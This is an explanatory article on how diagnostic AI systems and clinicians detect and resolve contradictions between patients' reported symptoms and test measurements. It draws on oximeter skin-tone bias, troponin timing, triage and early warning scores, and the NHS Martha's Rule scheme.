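# When symptoms and measurements disagree: how diagnostic AI detects the contradiction and when it should defer to a clinician

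## Background: symptoms, measurements and diagnostic systems

Diagnostic artificial intelligence is software that takes information about a patient and returns a diagnosis, a list of possible diagnoses or an estimate of risk. Some of that information comes from the patient, such as where it hurts, when it started and which tablets they take. Some comes from instruments and tests, such as a thermometer, a blood sample or an X-ray machine. The two usually broadly agree, but sometimes they conflict. For example, a patient may describe crushing chest pain when the heart tracing looks normal, or deny drinking when a blood test suggests otherwise. A doctor can then ask again, repeat the test or call a colleague. A diagnostic system first has to detect the disagreement, and then it needs a rule for when to carry on alone and when to hand the patient to a clinician.

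### Terms

*Self-report* is what the patient says or writes about symptoms, history or behaviour, including answers to a questionnaire. A *measurement* is a value or image that an instrument or test produces, such as an oxygen saturation, a potassium level or a chest X-ray. Much of what a hospital computer holds is strictly neither. When a triage nurse types "short of breath since Tuesday", the note is a clinician's version of the patient's self-report, and the nurse may have left out or reworded parts of it. Hospitals store large amounts of this text, so much of the research on diagnostic AI uses it, and a result about "the patient's account" may be a result about a nurse's summary of that account.

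A *contradiction* exists when two pieces of evidence about the same patient cannot both be true at face value, or when they point to opposite conclusions. For example, if a woman says she has never had an operation but her X-ray shows a metal hip, either one of these is wrong or the X-ray belongs to someone else. If a man says he is breathless but his blood oxygen is normal, both may be true, since people can be short of breath with plenty of oxygen in their blood. The two still conflict because his breathlessness suggests serious illness, while the normal reading makes it less likely.

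Missing data is a different problem from contradiction. If nobody attached the oxygen sensor, the man's complaint has no reading to conflict with, and the remedy is to attach the sensor. In ordinary uncertainty, the evidence is complete and consistent but too weak to settle the question. For example, a mild cough with a slightly raised temperature could be a cold or the start of pneumonia, and the two findings are consistent. Contradiction, missing data and ordinary uncertainty can all leave a system with the same middling probability, so a probability alone is a poor guide to what should happen next. When sources contradict each other, the specific thing to check is whether one of them is faulty.

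*Deferral* means that the system passes the decision to a clinician. *Abstention* means that the system withholds its prediction, whether or not anyone else takes the case. A symptom checker that ends a conversation with "unable to assess" has abstained, but it has deferred only if a clinician takes over the case.

### The systems

*Clinical decision support* is software that gives clinicians or patients case-specific alerts, risk scores or recommendations. Its oldest form is rule-based. Experts write conditions and consequences by hand, for example that a prescription for penicillin triggers a warning if the record lists a penicillin allergy. Anyone can read the rule and see why the alert fired, but a rule-based system catches a contradiction only if somebody anticipated that particular pair of findings and wrote a rule for it.

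A risk score adds up weighted findings and converts the total into a probability or a category. In CNA's *Dr ChatGPT is getting remarkably good at diagnosing health problems*, Andrew Parsons, a physician at the University of Virginia, gives the example of chest pain, for which doctors use scoring tools that combine symptoms and test results to estimate a patient's short-term chance of a heart attack. These tools take one value for each finding. If the patient told the nurse one thing and the record contains another, whoever fills in the form has to choose between them, and the score doesn't show that they disagreed.

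Image classifiers are neural networks, programs that learn from labelled examples to estimate the probability of each finding in a scan or photograph. IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared for sale, checks photographs of the retina for diabetic damage. Classifiers of this type don't take the patient's description of their symptoms as input, so any disagreement with the symptoms appears later, when somebody compares the output with the patient's history.

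Conversational systems run on large language models, which learn to continue text by training on very large collections of it. They accept free text, and many also accept images. Parsons describes a 65-year-old woman who gets winded on her morning walks, types that into a chatbot and reads that she may have a heart condition. The chatbot has only her self-report. In a hospital, the same model might receive the nurse's note, the blood results and the scan report in one long input. That input can contain a contradiction, and the format doesn't require the model to mention it.

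### How well the systems diagnose

The early landmark study, *Computer-aided Diagnosis of Acute Abdominal Pain* (de Dombal, Leaper and colleagues, 1972), followed 304 patients who arrived at the General Infirmary in Leeds with abdominal pain of recent onset. A registrar, a doctor in specialist training, took the history and examined the patient. The researchers entered those findings into a program that gave a probability for each of seven diagnoses, from appendicitis to "non-specific" pain, and did not show the output to the surgical team. In most cases an operation later established the diagnosis. The program's first choice matched the final diagnosis in 279 patients, or 91.8%, against 79.6% for the most senior clinician who saw each case. If anything, the comparison gave an advantage to the senior clinician, who often saw the patient hours later, when the signs had become clearer.

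In two of the program's 25 failures, the clinicians could not agree on the patient's findings, so nobody could enter an agreed version and the program produced no diagnosis. De Dombal's team described this as failing safe but still counted both cases as failures. It would now be called abstention, although the clinicians' disagreement triggered it, not the software. The program's input was a registrar's record of symptoms and physical signs, with little laboratory work, so the trial provides no evidence about conflicts between what patients report and their test results.

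*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reports a later, larger study in eight centres, with more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. The study compared a baseline period with a period in which doctors had the program. Initial diagnostic accuracy rose from 45.6% to 65.3%, and the rate of operations that found nothing to treat fell by almost half. A before-and-after design cannot separate the program's effect from the effects of anything introduced with it, such as a structured form that makes doctors ask every patient the same questions.

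Current systems are far more general. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) compared o1, a language model that OpenAI released in December 2024, with two attending (fully qualified) physicians. They used the records of 76 randomly selected patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The model and the physicians each listed possible diagnoses at three points in each patient's stay, and two other physicians scored the lists without knowing which came from the model.

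| Point in the stay | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The percentages are the share of patients for whom the list included the exact diagnosis or a very close one. The model's lead was largest at triage, when the record contains the least information. The model and the physicians worked only from text in the health record, without hearing the patient speak or looking at a scan. In a separate set of teaching cases, Brodeur's team also counted "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous ones a doctor must at least consider. On these, o1-preview, an earlier version of the model, was not significantly better than the physicians. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language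 model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield noted that the emergency results don't include an analysis of which patients the model gets wrong. The average would be the same whether its errors were random or concentrated among people with unusual presentations.

Brodeur's emergency test supplied whatever the record contained at each point. In a clinic, somebody also has to choose what to ask and which tests to order. Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which makes a language model play a panel of doctors, makes these choices step by step, as Lapid explains in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*. The preprint that introduced it, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), describes a test in which the system or a human doctor requests findings one at a time, and a second language model, the "gatekeeper", releases them from the case file. *Science* published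 new results in October 2026. On 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis in 83.2% and generalist physicians in 36.1%; on 325 emergency admissions, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%, according to the extracts in *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026). Most of that accuracy comes from the underlying model, since GPT-5 without the panel solved 78.9% of the difficult cases, as Infobae reported in *Microsoft afirma que su IA diagnosticó casos médicos complejos más del doble* (2026).

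The gatekeeper is the main weakness when it comes to studying contradictions. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) points out that the gatekeeper may make up an answer when the file doesn't contain one. A finding produced that way is not a measurement. The gatekeeper also supplies both the history and the test results, whereas on a ward, errors in a frightened patient's account and a loose sensor's readings arise independently.

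In another 2026 study, Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues gave 21 general-purpose language models 29 standardised cases in instalments, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. Once the models had all the information, they all named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. They did consistently badly at the earlier steps, when they had to list possible diagnoses, according to the hospital group's own release, Mass General Brigham's *AI chatbot lacks clinical reasoning*. This seems to conflict with o1's lead at triage in Boston, probably partly because the two studies used different standards. Rao's team scored the answers against the MSD Manual, a medical reference work, whereas the Boston study compared o1 with two doctors reading the same limited record. A list can be better than both doctors' and still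 fall well short of the manual. Neither comparison separates out the patients whose symptoms and measurements disagree.

### Likelihood ratios, Bayes' rule and the breathless patient

The Leeds program combined its findings using Bayes' rule, which remains the standard way to weigh a finding. A finding's *sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition who have the finding, and its *specificity* is the share of people without the condition who lack the finding. Calculating how likely a patient with the finding is to have the condition also requires the *prior probability*, the chance of the condition before anyone looked for the finding.

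The *likelihood ratio* puts sensitivity and specificity into a single number. It is how much more often the finding occurs in people with the condition than in people without it:

$$LR = \frac{P(\text{finding} \mid \text{condition})}{P(\text{finding} \mid \text{no condition})}$$

When the finding is present this equals sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity). A ratio above 1 makes the condition more likely, a ratio below 1 makes it less likely, and a ratio of exactly 1 means that the finding is useless. Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds, where a probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*):

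$$\text{odds after the finding} = \text{odds before} \times LR$$

A hypothetical patient reports breathlessness at rest, but her blood oxygen is normal according to a finger oximeter, a clip that estimates it by shining light through the fingertip. The question is whether she is seriously ill. All the numbers that follow are invented for illustration.

Suppose a patient has a 5% probability of serious illness before she describes her symptoms. Her odds are 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Suppose also that 60% of seriously ill people report breathlessness at rest and 20% of others do. This symptom then has a sensitivity of 60%, a specificity of 80% and a likelihood ratio of 0.60/0.20 = 3. If she reports it, her odds rise to about 0.158, which is a probability of 13.6%.

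Suppose that a normal oximeter reading occurs in 27% of seriously ill patients and 90% of others, a likelihood ratio of 0.27/0.90 = 0.3. Her normal reading lowers the odds of serious illness from 0.158 to about 0.047. This is a probability of 4.5%, slightly below the 5% estimated when she arrived.

Some people find the same sum easier with heads to count. Out of 10,000 such patients, 500 are seriously ill and 9,500 are not:

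| What the system has | Seriously ill | Not seriously ill | Probability of serious illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 500 | 9,500 | 5.0% |
| Report of breathlessness | 300 | 1,900 | 13.6% |
| Normal reading, no question asked | 135 | 8,550 | 1.6% |
| Report and normal reading | 81 | 1,710 | 4.5% |
| Report and low reading | 219 | 190 | 53.5% |

(Multiplying the two ratios assumes that, among the seriously ill, people who report breathlessness get normal readings just as often as people who don't, and likewise among everybody else. Real findings are often less obliging.)

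The two ratios multiply to 0.9, so the findings almost cancel, and the breathless patient's probability is 4.5%, close to the 5% for somebody about whom the system has no information. The system still needs to ask that person a first question, whereas the breathless patient already has one finding that would nearly triple her risk and another that would cut it by more than two thirds. If either finding is mistaken, the 4.5% is badly off. A system that keeps only the final percentage loses the record of this conflict, so it can't detect that the findings need checking.

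The calculation is also only as good as the frequencies used in it. Leaper, Horrocks and colleagues (1972), in *Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain using "Estimates" Provided by Clinicians*, ran the Leeds system on 472 patients, both with frequencies from the records of 600 earlier patients and with probabilities estimated by six clinicians. Such estimates vary a lot between people. Brodeur's team reused five primary care cases in which 553 practitioners had estimated the chance of a disease before and after a test result, and the practitioners' estimates varied much more than those of GPT-4 or o1-preview. The models' narrower spread does not show that they were more accurate, and overall o1-preview was only modestly closer to the reference values than GPT-4. However, o1-preview came much closer than GPT-4 or the clinicians on one post-test estimate, for cardiac ischaemia, a shortage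 of blood to the heart muscle.

For the breathless patient, the most doubtful figure may be the oximeter reading's likelihood ratio of 0.3. Oximeters misread some people, and if this reading is less trustworthy, the ratio should be closer to 1, which raises the probability from 4.5% back towards 13.6%. Whether a probability in that range warrants a referral depends on two things that Bayes' rule doesn't include: how bad it is to miss a serious illness and how bad it is to refer someone who is well.

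## Why self-report and measurement disagree

A woman may feel breathless despite a normal oximeter reading for several reasons. The oximeter may have misread her oxygen level. Her oxygen may fall only when she climbs stairs, and she was sitting down when the nurse took the reading. She may be anaemic, which can leave people short of breath without lowering their oxygen saturation. She may say "breathless" when she means that her chest feels tight, or the nurse may have typed the wrong thing. Finding the cause could take a blood sample, a walk down the corridor with the oximeter on, or another question. A system that detects only the conflict can't identify the cause, so its designers need to know how often each cause occurs and in which patients.

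### Faulty instruments

An oximeter estimates blood oxygen saturation from how much red and infrared light the finger absorbs, and skin pigment absorbs light too. To check the estimate, a clinician takes blood from an artery and measures its oxygen saturation in a laboratory analyser.

At the University of Michigan Hospital, from January through July 2020, patients on extra oxygen had their blood oxygen measured by oximeter and by arterial sample within ten minutes of each other. When the oximeter showed 92 to 96%, which looks fairly safe, the arterial sample was below 88% in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients. The gap was similar in intensive care units at 178 US hospitals, with 17.0% for Black patients and 6.2% for White patients. Doctors call low blood oxygen that the oximeter misses *occult hypoxaemia*.

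Most later studies also found that pulse oximeter errors vary with ethnicity. The systematic review *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation* covers 18 retrospective studies, 17 of which found this pattern. The exception was fairly small, with 194 patients. The gap also appears in children. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* reports occult hypoxaemia frequencies of 9.6% for Black patients and 5.8% for White patients.

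These studies used race or ethnicity as a crude stand-in for skin colour. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) instead measured skin colour with a spectrophotometer, a device that records how much light a surface reflects. The study tested five models of fingertip oximeter that the National Health Service in England had given to covid patients for use at home, and compared 11,018 readings with arterial blood samples from 903 patients in intensive care. At the same blood oxygen level, the readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher in patients with dark skin than in patients with light skin.

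Even a bias that small can cause harm. NHS guidance told people at home to seek medical help at 94% or below. Depending on the model, when the true saturation was 92% or lower, the oximeter still showed more than 94% in 1.2 to 26.9% of readings for light skin and 7.6 to 62.2% for dark skin. A small bias can have this effect because about nine in ten of the samples at or below 92% lay between 88% and 92%, where an extra point or two can determine whether the reading falls below the cutoff.

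The same bias makes oximeters miss more illness in dark-skinned patients but raise fewer false alarms. The exact figures may not apply to the home users these devices were meant for, who are usually less sick. Critically ill people often have poor circulation in their fingers, which can make the bias worse. Two earlier prospective studies of about 400 patients each had also reached opposite conclusions about skin tone, although both relied on subjective assessments of it.

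Whether missed readings lead to worse care is harder to establish. The meta-analysis *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* rates the evidence on racial differences in harm as insufficient for firm conclusions, though patients with occult hypoxaemia fairly consistently did worse than patients without it. A more immediate problem for a diagnostic system is how far to trust a normal oximeter reading. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* found that, on general wards of the US Veterans Health Administration, an earlier pair of matching oximeter and arterial readings gave some assurance that a later normal oximeter reading was right for White patients, but less for Black patients.

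Regulators have moved slowly. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended, but did not require, that manufacturers test oximeters on people with diverse skin tones. A study led by Johns Hopkins researchers found that only 25% of the agency's clearance summaries since 2016 contain any term relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour, Sleep Review reported. The FDA's stricter but still non-binding draft, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), recommends at least 150 participants and two separate measures of skin tone. The FDA also proposes a prominent label for devices that perform comparably across skin tones. By October 2026 the agency had not finalised the draft and ranked it among its second-tier priorities for the coming year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

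Martin's team doubts that the draft is strict enough. It would allow a difference of 1.5 points across a wide range of skin tones. That difference is at the top of the range the team measured, and it already produced large differences in missed illness. The team also criticised the international standard then in force, which required readings from only ten people and did not address skin tone. ISO's *Medical electrical equipment* (2026) replaced that edition in April.

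An instrument's bias can also carry over into scores that are recorded without naming the instrument. In sleep apnoea, breathing repeatedly stops or weakens during the night, and sleep clinics often grade the condition partly by how much the oxygen reading drops. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports that oxygen-based scoring picked up roughly 20% fewer of the breathing events visible in the airflow signal in Black participants than in White ones. A Black man who complains of exhaustion might therefore have "mild sleep apnoea" in his record, and software that receives only the grade has no record that an oximeter helped to produce it.

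### Bad timing

An accurate test can miss a condition if it is done at the wrong time. Troponin is a protein that leaks into the blood from damaged heart muscle, and its level takes time to rise. A patient who reaches hospital within an hour of the start of chest pain can have a normal troponin level despite having a heart attack, so hospitals often repeat the test.

Intermittent heart rhythm disturbances are a more extreme case. In an invented example, a woman has palpitations for ten minutes twice a week, at random times. That is 20 of the 10,080 minutes in a week, so a brief heart tracing would record an attack about once in 500 tries. The table is based on the assumptions that any recording that overlaps an attack will show it and that people without the disorder always have normal recordings.

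| Recording | Chance that it catches an attack | Likelihood ratio of a normal result |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-second tracing | 0.2% | 0.998 |
| 24-hour monitor | about 25% | about 0.75 |
| Two-week patch | about 98% | about 0.02 |

A likelihood ratio of 0.998 is almost no evidence, so the patient's normal ECG tracing hardly conflicts with her account. Two weeks of normal readings from a patch monitor would conflict with it strongly. If the record contains only "ECG normal", a system can't tell which test produced the result.

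A self-report also depends on when the patient gives it. Eze-Nliam, Cain and colleagues (2012), in *Discrepancies between the medical record and the reports of patients*, gave a health questionnaire to 62 patients at a Baltimore hospital with acute coronary syndrome, a sudden shortage of blood to the heart that includes heart attacks. They compared the answers with the admission notes, so both sources were accounts rather than measurements. The two sources agreed on angina, chest pain from a heart short of blood, slightly less often than expected by chance. For 32 of the 62 patients, the notes recorded angina and the questionnaire didn't. The researchers suggest that treatment may explain part of this disagreement. The doctors asked soon after the patients arrived, and the patients filled in the form an average of 1.7 days later, when their pain may have gone, so the two answers could both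 have been true when the patients gave them.

### Tests that measure something else

Radiologists commonly grade knee osteoarthritis from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, mostly by bone spurs and how much the space between the bones has narrowed. Many people have painful knees but a low grade. Their pain comes either from outside the knee, for example from stress or a back problem, or from something in the knee that the grade doesn't capture.

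*An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (Pierson, Cutler and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to separate these. Researchers usually train an image model to reproduce the radiologist's grade, but Pierson's team trained a neural network to predict, from the X-ray alone, the pain score each patient reported on a questionnaire. They trained it on 25,049 observations from 2,877 people who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it, and tested it on 11,320 observations from 1,295 others.

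Black patients in the data reported more pain than other patients. The radiologists' grade of the knee X-rays accounted for only 9% of this gap, whereas the network's predictions from the same X-rays accounted for 43%. So the X-rays contained signs related to the pain, many of which the standard grade did not capture. A doctor who concluded from the grade that such a patient was exaggerating would often have been wrong. Doctors also use the grade to help decide who gets a knee replacement, so the missed signs can affect treatment.

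The network still explained only 16% of the variation in pain across all patients, compared with 10% for the grade, so neither accounts for most of what makes one person's knee hurt more than another's. The study also didn't identify the feature the network used, so radiologists can't simply learn to look for it. But it is one of the few experiments to compare patients' own answers directly with an image, and the comparison revealed a flaw in the conventional way of reading the image.

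### Silent disease

A patient can also feel fine when the measurement is alarming. *Prevalence, Clinical Characteristics, and Mortality Among Patients With Myocardial Infarction Presenting Without Chest Pain* (Canto, Shlipak and colleagues, 2000) examined the hospital records of 434,877 Americans with confirmed heart attacks. A third had no chest pain when they arrived, though many of these had other symptoms, such as breathlessness. The patients without chest pain were older on average and more likely to be women or have diabetes, and 23.3% of them died in hospital, compared with 9.3% of those with chest pain. A system that treats missing chest pain as strong evidence against a heart attack will therefore miss heart attacks disproportionately among older people, women and people with diabetes.

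Silent hypoxaemia became well known during the covid pandemic, when some patients chatted comfortably with oxygen levels that would normally alarm a doctor. The urge to breathe depends largely on carbon dioxide, and a damaged lung can often still clear carbon dioxide after it starts failing to take in enough oxygen. Such a patient is accurately reporting how she feels when she says she is well, but her doctor can't judge her oxygen level from that report.

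The NHS gave people oximeters at home to catch low oxygen early. But a dark-skinned patient with silent hypoxaemia has no breathlessness to prompt a second look, and her oximeter is more likely to read too high. If it does, her symptoms and measurement are both falsely reassuring, and checking for contradictions can't catch the problem because the two agree.

### Mistaken reports

Patients also get things wrong. Across 13 conditions that affect heart treatment, the Baltimore researchers counted 180 discrepancies between the questionnaires and the admission notes, a little under a quarter of the comparisons they could make. In 99 of them (55%), the notes listed a condition that the patient didn't report. In another 53 (29.4%), the patient reported a condition that the notes didn't list. In the remaining 28, both sources mentioned the condition or habit but differed on its status, such as whether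 the patient still smoked.

Agreement between patients and their notes depended heavily on the condition. For diabetes it was almost perfect, probably because people who check their blood sugar and take drugs with no other use know that they have it. For an earlier heart attack it was only fair. Ten patients left out a heart attack that their notes listed, and nine reported one that their notes lacked. Some patients may never have understood what a scan had shown. Stress, drugs and acute illness also affect memory. Eze-Nliam and colleagues had no independent way to check which version was correct, so their figures can't show how often the patient was wrong.

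In the study, three patients reported cocaine use that was missing from their notes, and two omitted use that the notes contained. These numbers are tiny, but they don't fit especially well with denial, which doctors sometimes use to explain such gaps, particularly about drugs. The study also excluded anyone who tested positive on admission, and so perhaps the people with most reason to hide their use. Missing cocaine use matters because doctors generally avoid beta-blockers, a standard heart drug, when cocaine has caused the problem.

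People may find it harder to judge how ill they are than to recall a diagnosis. Nuernberger, Lehmann and colleagues (2025), in *Low health literacy is associated with patient–clinician discrepancy in the perceived severity*, had 257 adults in a German emergency department rate the severity of their condition on arrival. A nurse and a junior doctor rated it independently, and thirty days later specialists scored each case from the records. The patients' average rating was 5.3 out of 10, while the specialists' was 3.7. The patients' ratings had no correlation with the specialists' (−0.03, where 1 would be perfect agreement in ranking and 0 none). The correlation between the nurses' ratings and the specialists' was 0.22.

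That zero may overstate the disagreement, because the patient's score averaged four answers, about severity, urgency, pain and how far the symptoms restricted daily life, whereas the staff rated severity alone. A patient who correctly reports that a broken toe is very painful but not dangerous will seem to have misjudged his condition. The study also excluded everyone who came by ambulance, which probably removed many of the cases where patients and doctors would most obviously agree. After adjustment for age, sex, education and health literacy (the ability to find and use health information), however, each extra point in a patient's rating was associated with 21% higher odds that the specialists would judge the case severe.

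Patients with higher health literacy overrated their condition less often, but literacy explained at most 7% of the variation in the gaps between patients' and professionals' ratings. When the same hospital repeated the exercise with parents, health literacy made no measurable difference. *Greater parental health literacy does not improve assessment of their child's emergency* (Steinke, Milde and colleagues, 2026) compared how well different people's ratings picked out the severe cases among 182 children. It measured this as the probability that a randomly chosen severe case was rated higher than a randomly chosen milder one, so guessing would score 50%.

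| Who rated the child | Chance of ranking the severe case higher |
|---|---|
| Nurse | 75% |
| Doctor | 64% |
| Parent | 58% |
| Child | 53% |

The children's figure doesn't show that, from about the age of seven, how frightened a child felt became an increasingly good guide to how ill the child was. For a ten-year-old, the predicted chance of a severe outcome rose from about 20% at low anxiety to 70% at high anxiety. Asking about fear might therefore be useful even where asking about severity isn't, though this evidence comes from one hospital and only 28 severe cases.

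Steinke and colleagues also report that a third of the cases that parents underrated were severe, against 3% of those they overrated. Part of this difference arises because the specialists' score defined both whether the parent had underrated the case and whether it was severe, so a high score made both more likely. The difference therefore doesn't establish that a calm parent is a warning sign.

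### Stale and incomplete records

When a patient's account conflicts with the record, the record may be wrong. It may be out of date, because medication lists can include tablets that the patient stopped taking months ago and clinicians copy old entries into new notes. Records also leave things out. Nineteen of the Baltimore patients reported past bronchitis or pneumonia that their admission notes didn't mention, while only one had it in the notes but not on the questionnaire. A junior doctor admitting someone with a heart attack may reasonably not have asked about these illnesses, or not have written down the answer. Software that reads the note can easily mistake the omission for evidence that the patient never had them.

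Cancer trials provide better measurements of under-recording, because patients and doctors often grade the same side effects over the same period. *Symptomatic Toxicities Experienced During Anticancer Treatment* (Di Maio, Gallo and colleagues, 2015) compared patients' and doctors' reports of six side effects, including nausea, diarrhoea and loss of appetite, in 1,090 patients from three trials. Depending on the side effect, doctors failed to record it in 41 to 74% of the cases where patients reported it. Even when patients described it as "very much" of a problem, doctors missed it in 13 to 50% of cases. The patient is best placed to know whether she feels sick, so most of this gap is probably information lost on the doctor's side.

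Clinicians' symptom grades have their own value, though. In *Adverse Symptom Event Reporting by Patients vs Clinicians*, Basch, Jia and colleagues (2009) found that clinicians' grades better predicted death and emergency admission, while patients' grades matched their day-to-day health more closely. A clinician who hears "I'm exhausted" also sees how the patient walks into the room, and this partly influences the grade. A system that replaced the clinician's grades with the patient's would lose that information.

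Under-recording also limits what tests on hospital text can show. When Brodeur's team tested o1 against physicians on emergency records, neither the model nor the physicians could detect a contradiction between a measurement and a symptom missing from those records.

### Whom to believe

Neither the patient's report nor the measurement should automatically take priority. An oximeter can detect silent hypoxaemia, which the patient doesn't feel, but when the oximeter reads too high, the patient's breathlessness can be the only warning. A rule such as "prefer the objective value" would give the wrong answer in the second case.

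Such a rule would also be predictably unfair to some groups of patients. Oximeters overestimate oxygen levels more in patients with dark skin, and the standard knee grade explains little of the extra pain that Black patients report. In both cases the measurement makes a real problem look smaller, so patients from the affected group are more likely to seem as if they are exaggerating. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it *testimonial injustice* when prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker less credibility than she deserves. Software can have the same effect without any prejudice if it relies on a biased instrument equally for everyone.

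Patients' reports are much more reliable on some questions than on others. The patient is the best witness to whether she is in pain. She is one fallible source among several on whether she has had a heart attack before, and forgetting one can lead to the wrong risk score. The German studies suggest that nurses are better than patients at judging how dangerous a condition is, and a department that accepts every patient's own estimate of urgency will keep sicker people waiting. A system can accept that the pain is real and still doubt the patient's explanation of it.

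Designers therefore need error rates for each type of finding and, where these differ, for each group of patients. A blanket correction for race is inadequate because, as Martin and colleagues found, an oximeter's error depends on the model of device, the patient's skin tone and the oxygen level itself. They concluded that they couldn't derive one general piece of clinical guidance from this, but they recommend giving more weight to trends than to single readings, particularly in patients with darker skin. To follow that recommendation, a system has to store which device took each reading and when. For each symptom, it also has to store whether the patient reported it or a clinician summarised it.

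The disagreement itself may be useful. In the German adult study, the odds of a severe outcome rose by 27 or 30% (the abstract and the results section differ) for each point of discrepancy between the patient's rating and that of the nurse and doctor. This finding doesn't have the circularity of the parents' figures, because the specialists' score wasn't used to measure the gap. Nuernberger and colleagues suggest alerting a senior clinician whenever patient and doctor diverge widely, but they didn't test whether doing so would help.

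## How clinics and existing decision support handle conflicting evidence

Hospitals had procedures for conflicting evidence long before diagnostic AI. Staff repeat the test, watch the patient for longer or bring in a colleague, and in the meantime they treat the patient as possibly ill. Few procedures require staff to decide immediately whether the patient or the measurement is right.

### Repeating the test

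Because troponin takes time to rise, emergency departments take more than one blood sample from patients with chest pain. The European Society of Cardiology's 2023 guideline describes a one-hour version of this, with different cutoffs for each manufacturer's test. For one common test, the steps are:

1. Staff record a heart tracing and take blood on arrival. If the tracing shows the typical signs of a blocked artery, treatment starts without waiting for the blood result.
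2. A troponin level of 52 nanograms per litre or more makes a heart attack likely. A level below 5 rules one out, but only if the pain began more than three hours earlier.
3. Everyone else gives a second sample an hour after the first. A first level below 12 that then changes by less than 3 rules out a heart attack, while a change of 5 or more makes one likely.
4. Patients who still fit neither group stay under observation and give a third sample at three hours.

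Suppose a man arrives 40 minutes after the start of crushing chest pain, and his first level is 6, well within the normal range. An hour later it is 15, and the rise of 9 puts him in the "likely" group. The three-hour condition in step 2 is especially relevant to contradictions because it makes the meaning of a measurement depend on when the pain began, which only the patient can report.

Repeating a test helps when the first one was done too early or was spoiled by a random error, but not when the instrument is biased. An oximeter that reads too high on dark skin will probably read too high again five minutes later, so a doctor who suspects this needs an arterial blood sample instead. A series of normal troponin levels also leaves a patient's severe chest pain unexplained, and doctors still have to consider other causes, such as a torn aorta or a clot in the lung.

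### Triage and early warning scores

Triage nurses have only a few minutes per patient and can't wait for a second blood sample. In the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale that many American hospitals use, the nurse first asks whether the patient needs immediate life-saving treatment (level 1). The nurse then asks whether the patient is in a high-risk situation, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress, any of which can justify level 2. For the remaining patients, the nurse estimates how many kinds of test or treatment each will need. If a patient will need two or more, the nurse checks the vital signs, and an adult with a pulse above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute or an oxygen saturation below 92% may move up to level 2.

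A patient can therefore reach level 2 because of a symptom or a measurement, but the scale has no step in which normal vital signs move a patient with a red flag back down. The Manchester Triage System, which is common in Europe, has the same asymmetry. The nurse picks a flowchart for the patient's main complaint, works through the warning signs from most to least urgent, and stops at the first that applies.

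Early warning scores do a similar job for patients on a ward, but rely almost entirely on measurements. The Royal College of Physicians' NEWS2, the standard score for adults in English hospitals, gives points for abnormal breathing rate, oxygen saturation, blood pressure, pulse, temperature and consciousness, and for needing extra oxygen. A total of 5 or more triggers an urgent review, and 7 or more triggers an emergency one. A score of 3, the maximum, on any single item also prompts a review.

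A patient with a temperature of 38.5°C, a pulse of 105, an oxygen saturation of 95% and otherwise normal readings gets one point for each of those three values. The total is 3, and the usual response is to repeat the observations within four to six hours. The score has no item for pain or for a patient who says she feels much worse than yesterday. Oximeter errors also affect the score. A true saturation of 93% is worth two points, but if the device shows 94%, the patient gets only one.

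The college's guidance partly makes up for this by letting staff escalate care whenever they are worried, even when the score is low. In practice, this helps a worried patient only if a nurse or doctor shares the worry.

### Martha's Rule

Martha Mills, 13, died in 2021 after she injured her pancreas in a cycling accident and developed sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in a London hospital. Her parents repeatedly told staff that she was getting worse. A coroner found that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care promptly, as Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Martha’s Rule Expands Into Maternity Services And A&E* (2026) recounts.

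Martha's Rule, a patient-safety scheme, has three parts, according to NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026). Staff ask patients at least once a day how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse. Any member of staff can ask a different team for a review if colleagues aren't responding to a concern. Patients, families and carers can request the same review themselves. The scheme isn't a general second-opinion service, and people who request a review can't insist on a particular test or treatment.

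From September 2024 to July 2026, hospitals recorded 19,177 calls. Of these, 5,660 related to acute deterioration, and 749 led to a transfer, for example to intensive care. More detailed figures cover the 13,481 calls recorded by March 2026. Families and carers made 72% of those calls. Acute deterioration was the reason for 60% of calls from staff, 29% of calls from families and 20% of calls from patients.

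Since June 2025, hospitals have also recorded whether the patient's early warning score would have triggered a review anyway. They had an earlier score for 2,255 of the calls related to acute deterioration, and in 1,816 of these (81%) the score would not have triggered a review.

| What happened after the call | Score would have triggered a review | Score would not have |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer of care | 21% | 14% |
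| Other change in treatment | 62% | 55% |
| Advice only | 18% | 31% |

Even when the score looked acceptable, more than two thirds of these calls led to a change in care. The figures don't give the score's miss rate, because they cover only cases where someone called and a reviewer then agreed that the patient was deteriorating. Patients whom a doctor was already seeing because of their score had less reason to call. NHS England warns against using the data to compare escalation tools.

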